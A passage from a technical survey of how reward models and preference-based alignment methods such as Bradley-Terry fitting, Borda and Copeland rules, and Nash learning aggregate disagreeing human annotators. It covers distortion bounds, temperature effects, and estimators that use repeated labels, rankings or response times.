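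When every pair is labeled once, the majority on each pair is just that one label, so an answer's number of wins equals the number of answers it beats. If the labels agree with some ranking, sorting the answers by wins gives that ranking. The top answer has never lost, so its reward is infinite unless the fit includes a penalty.

The theorem concerns majorities in the data, which can differ from those in the population. Suppose a prompt has ten answers and, for each of the 45 pairs, 90% of people prefer the same answer. If a different random person labels each pair, the chance that all 45 labels match the population's majorities is below 1%. More labels per pair would make the data more representative, but the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem may help explain why the fitted reward is consistent with the labels developers have, but it doesn't show that the reward reflects what most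 people want.

For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues also propose changing the loss by replacing each pair's labels with one label for the majority's choice, then fitting as usual. The resulting rewards rank options by how many others they beat by majority, which is the *Copeland rule*. In the example with 60% and 88% preferences, A beats both B and C, so it ranks first. If every option has its own reward and the voters' rankings are complete, this method satisfies both axioms.

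The method needs enough labels to establish the majority on every pair, and it treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one. The reward gaps therefore no longer reflect how often people choose one option over another. Adding a near-duplicate can still change the winner if the majorities form a cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win. Adding a copy of C gives B a second win, so B ranks first.

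With linear rewards, even this method can overrule a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues prove that the same is true of every rule that uses only the direction of each majority, because sometimes no linear reward can produce the ranking those majorities imply. Their solution considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect all unanimous preferences. Of the options that can come first in such a ranking, it chooses the one with the most majority wins, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The result satisfies both axioms. Like the Copeland rule, it doesn't measure how much better one option is than another. Ge and colleagues present it as a theoretical result and don't test it on real reward models.

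### Choosing the comparisons instead

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss but change the comparison data. For linear rewards, a comparison of x with y affects the fit only through the difference between their feature vectors. They prove that if these difference vectors cover all directions uniformly and have equal lengths, the fitted reward satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody compared, as long as at least two voters differ.

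The proof represents each voter's preferences as a direction. Uniform data favors no direction, so for a weight vector θ of a given length, a voter's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's direction, and a smaller angle gives a lower loss. If θ ranks some pair against every voter's preference, it can be rotated to reduce its angle with every voter's direction at once. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original θ wasn't the best fit.

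Both conditions matter, because even when the directions are uniform, long differences influence the fit more than short ones. Developers can equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the six-option example, this puts c′ above c even though the directions are far from uniform. But this scaling also makes the fit treat a tiny difference between two answers like a large one, so the rewards no longer maximize the likelihood of the choices under the original model.

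Covering all directions is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons this would take and whether uniform coverage is the right goal when some kinds of answers are much more common than others.

Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, but it may not always be desirable. If 51% of voters share one direction and 49% share another, the axiom requires the reward to follow the first group completely, and to switch to the second if 2% of voters change sides. Ordinary maximum likelihood would instead give a direction between the two.

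## How temperature separates the limiting reward from average utility

The limiting reward depends on the annotators' temperature as well as on their utilities and the pairs they compare. Temperature can change which option gets the highest reward, even though it does not affect which option has the highest average utility.

Suppose all annotators have the same inverse temperature β, and write ū(x) for the average utility of option x. The fitted model uses an inverse temperature of 1, so the annotators' β affects the scale of the limiting reward r. Dividing r by β puts it on the same scale as ū.

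### When choices are nearly random

For small t, σ(t) is close to the straight line 1/2 + t/4, with an error of order t³. If β is small, each person therefore picks x over y with probability close to 1/2 + β(u(x) − u(y))/4. Averaging over people gives

p(x ≻ y) ≈ 1/2 + β(ū(x) − ū(y))/4.

A reward of βū predicts the same probabilities to the same accuracy for every pair. So as β falls to 0, r/β approaches ū up to an added constant. This holds whichever pairs people compare, as long as the comparison graph is connected.

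The next term in the approximation shows where the error comes from. Let d be the gap u(x) − u(y) for a randomly drawn person. The population log-odds are then approximately

β·E[d] − (β³/12)·(E[d³] − E[d]³).

The second term is zero if everyone has the same gap. If a few people favor x by a wide margin and the rest slightly favor y, E[d³] is large, and the log-odds understate x's average lead.

However, noisy choices also require more labels, so the limit is most accurate at the temperatures where reaching it takes the most data. An analyst cannot gain this accuracy by putting a smaller β into the fitted model, because that only rescales the rewards.

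If people differ in β, the same derivation gives the average over people of β times utility, so people who choose more consistently get more weight. In the line-judging experiment described earlier, the most sensitive person would get six times the weight of the least sensitive.

### When choices are nearly certain

As β grows, σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) approaches 1 for everyone who values x more and 0 for everyone who values y more. The population preference probability therefore approaches the share of people who prefer x, with indifferent people counting as half. Multiplying one person's utilities by a thousand would not change this limit, because it depends only on which option each person prefers. If people disagree about every pair, the limiting rewards stay finite, so r/β approaches zero however large the gaps in average utility are.

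*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result for rewards that are linear in known features. If a model is given the same two-way choices in use as in training and picks each answer with its fitted probability, then on average everyone fares exactly as if a randomly drawn annotator had made each choice. With error-free annotators, this amounts to counting votes on every question.

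Such a rule can lose nearly all the achievable benefit if a small group cares intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, including decisions about kidney allocation and language-model answers, because the preferences didn't follow that pattern.

### Two types of people and three responses

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which temperature changes the winner. Two equally common types of people attach these utilities to three responses:

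| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If all pairs are equally common, the limiting rewards rank the responses by Borda score. At a temperature of 1, A beats B with probability 0.498, A beats C with probability 0.575, and B beats C with probability 0.520. The Borda scores, which count a response as beating itself half the time, are 0.524 for A and 0.507 for B, so A ranks first even though B has the higher average utility. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities are 0.486, 0.554 and 0.553, and B ranks first with a score of 0.522 to A's 0.513. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.6.

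The first type prefers A to B by 5, and the second prefers B to A by 6. At a temperature of 1, both types choose their favorite more than 99% of the time, so the difference between 5 and 6 hardly affects the choice probabilities. The second type also prefers B to C by 5, but the probability of choosing B is again close to 1, so this lead barely makes up for B's deficit of 3 among the first type. A's gaps with C are only 2 for the first type and −1 for the second. The probability curve is still steep at these values, so the choice probabilities reflect nearly all of the difference between them.

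The next table gives the limiting rewards divided by β, with C's reward set to zero.

| | Average utility | τ = 10 | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead over C | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| B's lead over C | 1 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 10, the rewards nearly match the average utilities. At 0.1, the two types almost always prefer opposite options in each of the three pairs, so the votes on each pair split evenly and the rewards are almost equal.

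How often each response is sampled can also reverse the order. Suppose the temperature is 1 and A and B are drawn equally often. If C makes up 2% of the draws, B has the higher Borda score, 0.5014 against 0.5005. If C makes up 4%, A leads by 0.5020 to 0.5018. B beats A slightly more than half the time, but A beats C more often than B does, so A moves ahead once C's share passes about 3.7%.

More data would not undo this reversal, but how much the reversal matters in practice depends on how developers use the rewards. The rewards of A and B differ by less than 0.005 in both cases. A policy that always picks the top response would switch completely, but one with a drift penalty of weight 0.1 would shift the relative probability of A and B by only about 4%.

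Shirali and colleagues also describe three equally common types of people who want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

At a temperature of 1, with all lengths equally common, medium summaries beat each of the others 50.3% of the time and get the highest reward, despite having the lowest average utility. At a temperature of 2, they win only 47.6% of the time and rank last, which matches their average utility. If people chose without error, medium summaries would win two-thirds of their comparisons, because for each alternative, two of the three types of people prefer the medium summary.

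For a more realistic case, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people reported how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They grouped people by political leaning and used a choice model to infer each group's utilities for the four possible answers. The third answer had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. The fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers also changed the Borda winner. Because the utilities come from a model and the researchers selected the question, this example shows that realistic opinions can produce such reversals, but not how often they do.

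### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues use *distortion*, a concept from voting theory, to measure how much average utility a method can lose. They scale everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. For each population, they divide the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility the method delivers with unlimited data. The distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the highest achievable average utility.

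A technical reason for judging policies by average utility is that choices determine each type's utilities only up to an additive constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' utilities ranks the responses the same way whatever those constants are. Weighting all people equally makes this sum the average.

A ratio, however, does depend on the constants. In the example with two types, picking A instead of B gives a ratio of 5/4.5, or 1.11. Subtracting 1 from every utility changes no choice but raises the ratio to 4/3.5, or 1.14. Alipour and Goyal count this as a limitation of the framework, because people are assumed to compare options by differences in utility while distortion measures the result as a ratio. At β = 1, an option worth 0.01 to everyone would get 48% of the votes against one worth 0.1, although by the ratio it is ten times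 worse.

When utilities lie between 0 and 1, β determines how often someone picks the worst possible option over the best one. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a person who does this 1% of the time. That person's β is log 99, or about 4.6.

### Bounding the curve with straight lines

Average utility is hard to recover because the logistic curve is nonlinear. Gölz and colleagues therefore bound the curve above and below with straight lines, which one can average over people without knowing how their utilities vary.

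For a utility gap d between −1 and 1, the choice probability is σ(βd). Define two slopes:

- S = β/4 is the slope of the curve at d = 0, where it is steepest.
- s = σ(β) − 1/2 is the slope of the straight line joining the curve's points at d = 0 and d = 1.

S is always larger than s. The *linearization lemma* then states that for any two options,

s·ū(x) − S·ū(y) ≤ p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ S·ū(x) − s·ū(y).

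To prove the upper bound, take one person with gap d = u(x) − u(y). If d is positive or zero, the curve bends downward and lies below its tangent at 0, so σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most S·u(x) − S·u(y). Replacing the second S with the smaller s can only increase this, because u(y) is not negative. If d is negative, the curve bends upward and lies below the line joining its points at −1 and 0, so σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most s·u(x) − s·u(y). Replacing the first s with S can only increase this, because u(x) is not negative. Both cases give the bound S·u(x) − s·u(y), and averaging it over people gives the upper half of the lemma. Swapping x and y gives the lower half.

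If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the upper bound implies that S·ū(x) ≥ s·ū(y). The average utility of y is then at most κ times that of x, where

κ = S/s = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This factor is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. It approaches 1 as β falls to 0, which matches the result for nearly random choices, and it grows like β/2 when β is large. For the person who errs 1% of the time, it is 2.34.

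### Populations that no method can tell apart

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below κ if each person gives only one label, even with unlimited people. They construct a population that splits 50–50 on every pair, even though one option is much better than the others on average.

Suppose there are many options and β = 5. A minority of 19.9% of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special option, while the majority picks against it only 62% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other options also split evenly, because each person values those options equally. But the special option has an average utility of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for each of the others.

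Every label is then a fair coin flip, and the data would look the same whichever option were special. With m options, any method must pick at least one of them with probability at most 1/m. If that option is the special one, the method almost never picks it when m is large. The ratio in this example approaches 2.48. Replacing 0.1 with ever smaller values and adjusting the size of the minority raises the ratio up to κ = 2.53.

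Knowing β doesn't help, because the construction already uses the true value. If people give two or more labels each, correlations between a person's labels could reveal the special option. But Gölz and colleagues show, by adjusting the utilities so that the special option narrowly loses all its comparisons, that the same bound applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an option that loses to every other option by majority. Choosing by Borda score satisfies the 1/m condition, so extra labels per person don't get reward-based training below κ.

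### From a quadratic to a linear bound for Borda

A policy that always picks the response with the highest limiting reward picks the Borda winner, provided the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Gölz and colleagues proved that this policy's distortion is at most κ², which grows like β²/4. They applied the lemma first to the Borda winner's comparisons and then to those of the option with the highest average utility, and each application contributed a factor of κ.

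Alipour and Goyal found a bound of 2κ, or β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which grows only linearly. Their proof compares both options with the same baseline, so most of the loss cancels. In a slightly condensed form, it starts from an imaginary option that is worth 0 to everyone. Let h be this option's Borda score, v the average utility of a randomly drawn opponent, x̂ the Borda winner and x* the option with the highest average utility. Three facts follow from the shape of the curve:

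1. The Borda score of x̂ is at most h + S·ū(x̂), because the curve is nowhere steeper than S.
2. The Borda score of x* is at least h + s·(ū(x*) − v). For people who value x* at least as much as the opponent, x* wins with probability at least 1/2 plus s times the gap, while the worthless option wins at most half the time. For everyone else, x* still does no worse than the worthless option, and the gap is negative.
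3. The worthless option's score h is at most 1/2 − s·v.

Since x̂ has the highest Borda score, the first two facts imply S·ū(x̂) ≥ s·(ū(x*) − v). Its score is also at least 1/2, the average score, so the first and third facts imply S·ū(x̂) ≥ s·v. Adding the two inequalities gives 2S·ū(x̂) ≥ s·ū(x*), so ū(x*)/ū(x̂) is at most 2κ.

The new bound is tighter than the old bound, κ², only when κ exceeds 2, which happens once β passes about 3.8. At β = 1, the old bound is 1.17 and the new one is 2.16. As β approaches 0, the old bound correctly approaches 1, while the new one approaches 2. The table uses the smaller of the two.

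| β | Unavoidable factor κ | Borda: worst case at least | Borda: worst case at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.0 |

The lower bound in the third column comes from a three-option construction by Gölz and colleagues, in which nearly all comparisons involve the same opponent. A small group values the best option only slightly less than this opponent, but its members usually vote for the opponent. As β grows, the lower bound approaches β, so the linear upper bound has the right order of growth.

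Alipour and Goyal state their result for β ≥ 1 and for voters who rank all the options by repeatedly choosing a favorite from those left. But their proof uses only the probabilities for pairs, and they note that the result also holds when some options appear more often than others.

They prove the same upper bound of 2κ for the Copeland rule, which counts each option's majority wins, and show that its distortion also approaches β or more for large β. Switching from Borda to Copeland therefore doesn't improve the worst case much. The worst case is much worse if people name only their favorite option and the one with the most first choices wins. The distortion can then be roughly half the smaller of e^β and the number of options, because many similar good options split the vote.

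### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the unavoidable factor κ exactly. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, without fitting rewards. Such a policy is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response a random annotator prefers wins. The policy may need to mix several responses because majority preferences can form a cycle.

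The proof applies the lemma once, with x drawn from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. By the definition of a Nash policy, x wins at least half the time on average. The lemma gives 0 ≤ S·ū(Nash policy) − s·ū(best policy), so the ratio of the best policy's average utility to the Nash policy's is at most κ.

In the example with two types of people, B beats both A and C by a narrow majority at a temperature of 1. Nash learning therefore picks B, which has the highest average utility, regardless of how often C appears in the data. But in the example with summaries, medium wins both of its comparisons, so Nash learning makes the same mistake as the fitted reward. Nash learning still has a better worst case than the fitted reward, and its choice doesn't depend on how often each pair is sampled, as long as people sometimes compare every pair.

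### Staying close to the starting model

The Borda bounds don't carry over to training with a drift penalty, because getting the rewards in the right order is no longer enough. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also makes this point.

Gölz and colleagues study policies within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the starting model, and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. They show that limiting the divergence is equivalent to penalizing it, since each penalty weight gives the same policy as some limit. The proof for Nash learning still works, so the distortion of Nash learning remains κ. For reward-based training, including direct preference optimization, they prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

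In a numerical example of their construction, β = 10 and there are three responses, A, B and C. About 0.045% of people value B at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. The average utility of A is about 0.1, 220 times that of B, and 73% of people choose A over B.

A and B nearly always lose to C, but B wins about 5.0 times in 10,000 and A only 3.5 times, because the tiny minority picks B over C almost every time. If C makes up more than 99.94% of the sampled responses, these rare wins outweigh the direct comparisons of A with B, and B gets the higher reward.

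This matters only when the policy cannot choose C. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. The limit on drift then lets the policy move between A and B but not reach C. Training on the fitted reward puts almost all the probability on B, although A is 220 times better on average.

The example depends on an extreme mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model, which almost never produces the response that dominates the data. Gölz and colleagues keep C out of reach by making the starting model's probability of C smaller than e^(−2e^β), which is about e^(−44,000) for β = 10. They left open what happens when the comparison data come from the starting model itself.

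In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) study reward-based training with *clipped* rewards, which are kept within set limits. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparison data and their distribution under the starting model. Let ρ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. In a representative range of penalty weights, the distortion is of order βρ, up to logarithmic factors. If the two distributions are the same, it is of order β, which is the best order any method can achieve.

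The two results are consistent because ρ is at least of order e^β in the construction by Gölz and colleagues, so a loss proportional to βρ can grow exponentially. With a less extreme mismatch, the policy can move enough probability to C to recover much of the lost utility. Oko and colleagues conclude that disagreement among users doesn't usually make reward-based training fail, and that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. However, a distortion of order β describes how the loss grows without giving the constant, so it doesn't show that reward-based training matches Nash learning at any particular β.

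Developers who reuse old comparisons for a new model, or who collect answers from many models, would have a larger ρ than those who sample from the model they are about to train.

How pairs are chosen for comparison also matters. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the two members of a pair aren't drawn independently, reward-based training can have unlimited distortion at any β above 0. This is consistent with the limit for nearly random choices, because that limit fixes the population and the pairs while β falls, whereas their result fixes β and allows arbitrarily unfavorable populations and pairs. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

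The results therefore rest on different assumptions:

| Method | Policy | Compared pairs | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per person | Unrestricted | Any | At least κ |
| Nash learning | Unrestricted or close to the starting model | Any, if every pair sometimes occurs | κ |
| Highest fitted reward | Unrestricted | Independent draws | At most the smaller of κ² and 2κ |
| Training on fitted rewards | Close to the starting model | Independent draws, unlike the starting model | Can grow exponentially in β |
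| Training on clipped rewards | Close to the starting model | Drawn from the starting model | Order β |
| Training on fitted rewards | Close to the starting model | Correlated draws | No upper limit |

### How much people disagree

All these bounds are for the worst-case population, and real populations may agree much more. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a bound for Nash learning that takes agreement into account. It uses each person's *shortfall*, the utility of their favorite response minus the utility of the one they get. Shortfalls also lie between 0 and 1, and two responses differ by the same amount in shortfall as in utility, with the sign reversed. Applying the lemma to shortfalls shows that the average shortfall under Nash learning is at most κ times the smallest average shortfall any single policy can achieve.

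If β = 5 and the best policy gives people an average of 0.05 less utility than their favorite would, Nash learning gives them at most 0.13 less. If everyone has the same favorite and the policy can choose it, the loss is zero at any temperature. Adding a constant to a person's utilities changes the ratio of average utilities but not this comparison, as long as the utilities stay between 0 and 1.

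Brodkey and colleagues use the result to serve different policies to different, possibly overlapping groups of users, with one label per person and a record of each person's groups. In an experiment based on human ratings of four coffees, they simulated one comparison per person for training and measured average utility on held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, the best achievable average utility was 1.08 times the average delivered, compared with 1.28 times when Nash learning gave everyone the same policy.

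## What more must be recorded to recover the average reward

No method can recover average utilities when anonymous annotators each give one label, however many annotators there are, because populations with different averages can produce the same data. Developers would also have to record, for example, which labels came from the same person or how long each choice took. In the examples below, β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

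### Two populations with the same votes

Suppose two populations compare options A, B and C, and everyone in both finds B and C equally good. In the first population, everyone slightly prefers A to the other two. In the second, 70% of people prefer A more strongly than the first population does, and 30% strongly dislike it.

| Population | Share of people | Chance of picking A over B | Gap between A and B | Average gap |
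|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.563 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 70% | 0.80 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| | 30% | 0.01 | −4.60 | |

In both populations, A beats each of B and C with probability 0.563, and B beats C half the time. If each person gives one anonymous label, the data therefore have the same distribution in both populations, and any method must give the same answers. Maximum likelihood puts A ahead by 0.25 in both, even though A has the highest average utility in the first population and the lowest in the second.

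Shirali and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find the order of the average utilities more often than guessing would. Their theorem covers any continuous choice curve, with at least two options and two types of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for error-free choices, and Procaccia and colleagues had proved one for the Bradley-Terry model.

One of the proofs multiplies everyone's utilities in any population by a large number γ, then adds indifferent people until the original ones make up 1/γ of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but the labels approach coin flips. For example, if one person in 10,000 favors A over B by 10,000 and everyone else is indifferent, A leads by 1 on average but wins only 50.005% of comparisons. For any sample size, a large enough γ makes the labels look like coin flips, which contain no information about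 which option is best. This proof needs unlimited utilities, but the lower bound on distortion shows that a loss remains even when utilities lie between 0 and 1.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that some people might call two answers equally good if they could, but a forced choice hides this. A split vote can therefore come from lasting differences between people, hidden ties, or both.

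### Two labels from the same person

Asking each person to compare A and B twice would distinguish the two populations. If people's errors are independent, both answers favor A 32% of the time in the first population and 45% of the time in the second.

In general, let q be one person's probability of picking x over y, so that p is the average of q. The probability J that both of a person's answers favor x is the average of q², so J − p² is the variance of q across people. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the fitted reward. Let m be the average utility gap and V the variance of the gap across people. Expanding the logistic curve around m gives

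p ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)·V, with V ≈ (J − p²)/σ′(m)².

Ordinary maximum likelihood leaves out the second term. When m is positive, σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement pulls p toward 1/2 and makes the uncorrected gap too small. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no estimator that minimizes a sum of losses over labels, as maximum likelihood does, can recover V from single anonymous labels.

In the earlier population where half the people favor A over B by 2 and the rest are indifferent, the correction moves the estimated gap from 0.80 to 1.01, close to the true average of 1. In the second population in the table, however, it moves the estimate from 0.25 to 0.61, further from the true −0.41. The variance measures how much people disagree but not which side feels more strongly, and the formula leaves out the higher-order terms that depend on that difference in strength.

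The correction requires one more label per person and a record linking that person's two labels. Since few annotators see the same pair twice, Shirali and colleagues train a network on linked labels for different pairs and use it to predict J. They tested the method on a simulated population with three equally common types, whose favorite answers lay 10 places apart on a circle of 40. Direct preference optimization favored the middle type's answers, although the other two types' favorites had higher average utility. The corrected version favored the other two types' favorites, and it came even closer to the best policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory requires.

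The method also assumes that the errors in a person's two answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, J rises to p, and the correction treats random errors as firm opinions.

### Labels from every type of person

If developers know which types of people exist, they can ask one person of each type about every pair. Suppose there are K equally common types with utility gaps Δ₁, …, Δ_K. Each type's odds of picking x are e^(Δ_k), so the odds that all of them pick x rather than all picking y are the product of these, e^(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K). Among unanimous panels, x therefore wins with probability

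σ(Δ₁ + … + Δ_K) = σ(K·average gap).

An analyst can keep only the unanimous panels, fit the Bradley-Terry model to them, and divide the fitted rewards by K. This method is the basis of a loss for direct preference optimization by Shirali and colleagues, who prove that the loss is consistent for the policy that is best on average.

The loss ignores every panel whose members disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent loss must do this if it depends on the answers only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give them. This follows from dividing the probability of each voting pattern by the probability that everyone picks y. For a split panel, the result is e raised to the sum of the gaps of only those types that picked x. Populations with the same average gap can differ in this sum, so no contribution from split panels can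 cancel out in all of them. The argument seems to work for two or three types as well.

Keeping only unanimous votes can discard almost all of the data. To represent the second population in the table, a panel needs seven people from the majority and three from the minority. Unanimous votes from such panels would give exactly the right average gap of −0.41, but only about one panel in 79,000 would be unanimous.

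In a test with a language model, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Reward models trained in the usual way agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and those trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. The figures for direct preference optimization were 67.4% and 71.7%. But the researchers drew new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the labels they discarded.

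A less wasteful solution is to fit a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the comparisons for training. This uses all the data and is still consistent, but developers have to train and store one model per type.

Both approaches depend on knowing the types. If a panel is two people picked at random instead of one from each type, the odds of a unanimous vote for x are p²/(1 − p)², and the method returns the pooled log-odds of 0.25. The average also leaves out the utilities of any type missing from the panels.

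### Rankings of three or more options

A ranking contains several linked choices by the same person, so it can reveal some of what repeated labels reveal without a record of identities. Suppose people rank A, B and C in the way that Zhu and colleagues assumed, by repeatedly picking a favorite from those left. This is the *Plackett-Luce model*, and it implies the same pairwise probabilities as before. The two populations in the table would then rank A as follows:

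| Population | A first | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Second | 47% | 19% | 34% |

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state that identifying hidden annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses rather than pairs. They credit this result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025).

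Three responses may still be too few. *MoPLEx* (2026) proves that for k types who follow the Plackett-Luce model, different mixtures can produce the same distribution of rankings of m responses whenever m ≤ 2k − 1. Ruling this out requires ranking at least four responses for two types and at least six for three. In its experiments, a method that used only pairs did no better than guessing when looking for three or four types, while longer rankings made it possible to find them.

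These results concern the worst case. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies a weaker requirement for two types, *generic identifiability*, which allows exceptions that make up a negligible share of all possible rewards. With n options, two types have 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 reward gaps for each type and the share of people in the first. Pairs give n(n − 1)/2 probabilities, which can be enough only if there are at least five options. The populations in the table would still be exceptions after adding any number of options as good as B.

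Chidambaram and colleagues fit such a mixture by alternating between estimating each annotator's type and refitting a policy for each type. Shirali and colleagues object that this procedure is complex and isn't guaranteed to find the right types. The analyst also has to choose the number of types. If the analyst chooses too few, the fit can at best approach the closest mixture the model allows, and that mixture's average can still be wrong.

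### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference between two options. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility when each person gives only one anonymous label. It assumes the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard psychological account of quick decisions. While a person chooses between x and y, a running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate equal to the utility gap v = u(x) − u(y), with random noise added. The person picks x when the total reaches a boundary b, and y when it reaches −b.

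If one ignores the time, x wins with probability σ(2bv), so this is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b. A person with a higher boundary is more cautious and makes fewer errors. The time adds information about the size of the gap. Scoring a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, the average score is tanh(bv), so the total ends at b·tanh(bv) on average. Since it drifts at rate v, the average decision time must be

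b·tanh(bv)/v.

With b = 1/2, so that β = 1, people in the first population in the table take 0.25 time units on average to choose between A and B. In the second population, people who prefer A take 0.22 on average and those who dislike it take 0.11. The minority's shorter response times reveal strong feelings that can't be seen in the votes.

The estimator multiplies each person's score z by a weight w(t) that depends on the decision time t, then averages the results. For a person with gap v, the choice and the time are independent, so the estimate is unbiased if the mean of w(t) is v/tanh(bv). Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth function satisfies this for every v. It is close to b/t − 1/b for fast choices and falls quickly to zero for slow ones. With b = 1/2, a choice made in 0.05 time units has a weight of 8, one made in 0.25 has 0.31, and one made in 0.5 has 0.01. In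 the second population, the average converges to the correct value, −0.41.

The estimate is noisy because a few fast choices dominate the average. If everyone were indifferent, the estimate from one label would have a variance of about 12.9, compared with 4 for the usual estimate from choices alone. Removing the bias therefore takes about three times as many labels to reach the same standard error.

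We also have to estimate the boundary b from the data. Echenique and colleagues use the fastest responses, because the frequency of very short times depends mainly on the distance to the boundary. They average e^(−λt) over all responses to get L(λ). When λ is large, only short times matter in this average, and −log L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b as λ grows. Comparing L at λ and 4λ removes most of the remaining bias, but convergence is slow because λ has to increase very slowly with the sample size. The estimate of average utility is still consistent when the weights use the estimated boundary. If utility is linear in known features, ordinary least squares on the weighted scores estimates the average of people's feature weights. A planner could then find the option with the highest average utility, avoiding the limit that applies when only choices are recorded.

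In simulations with up to a million labels for a single pair and ten million for linear utilities, the error of the response-time estimate kept falling, while the error of the Bradley-Terry fit leveled off. The researchers also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person separately and averaged the weights, then tried to recover that average from random samples of the choices that didn't identify who made them. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate pointed about 3.6 degrees away from the average, and the Bradley-Terry fit about 6.5 degrees. The gain is modest, and the task had only two features, amount and delay.

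The most questionable assumption is that everyone has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries vary, the uncorrected boundary estimate approaches the lowest one in the population. The resulting weights are wrong for everyone more cautious, whose boundaries are higher. If someone's boundary is twice the one used, the formula for w(t) implies that a small utility gap is estimated at about 11% of its true size. The estimated average reward would mostly reflect the least cautious annotators. Fitting a separate boundary for each group helps if developers can observe what makes people cautious, such as the type of task.

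Reading time is another problem. A constant delay before people start to decide makes the two-λ boundary estimate grow without limit. A version with three values of λ corrects for this, but the problem remains unsolved when delays vary from person to person. This matters for language models because reading two long answers may take much longer than choosing between them. Timing the choices would take almost no effort, but the standard data sets for training language models don't include response times.

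### Annotators who differ in reliability

A simpler model lets annotators differ only in how consistently they choose. Annotator k picks x over y with probability

σ(α_k(r(x) − r(y))),

where everyone shares the reward r and α_k is that person's own inverse temperature. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, also allow α_k to be zero or negative. Zero means that the annotator answers at random. A negative value means that they consistently choose the worse option, so reversing their labels makes them useful. The method fits r and all the α_k together by maximum likelihood, and only requires a record of who gave each label.

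One annotator's labels can't separate α_k from the reward gap, but if two annotators judge the same pair many times, the ratio of their log-odds is the ratio of their α values. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine everything except the zero point and scale of the rewards if shared pairs with unequal rewards link all the annotators who don't answer at random, and the pairs these annotators judged link all the options. In their experiments, however, each annotator labeled different pairs, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the method relied on the shared reward function to connect the annotators.

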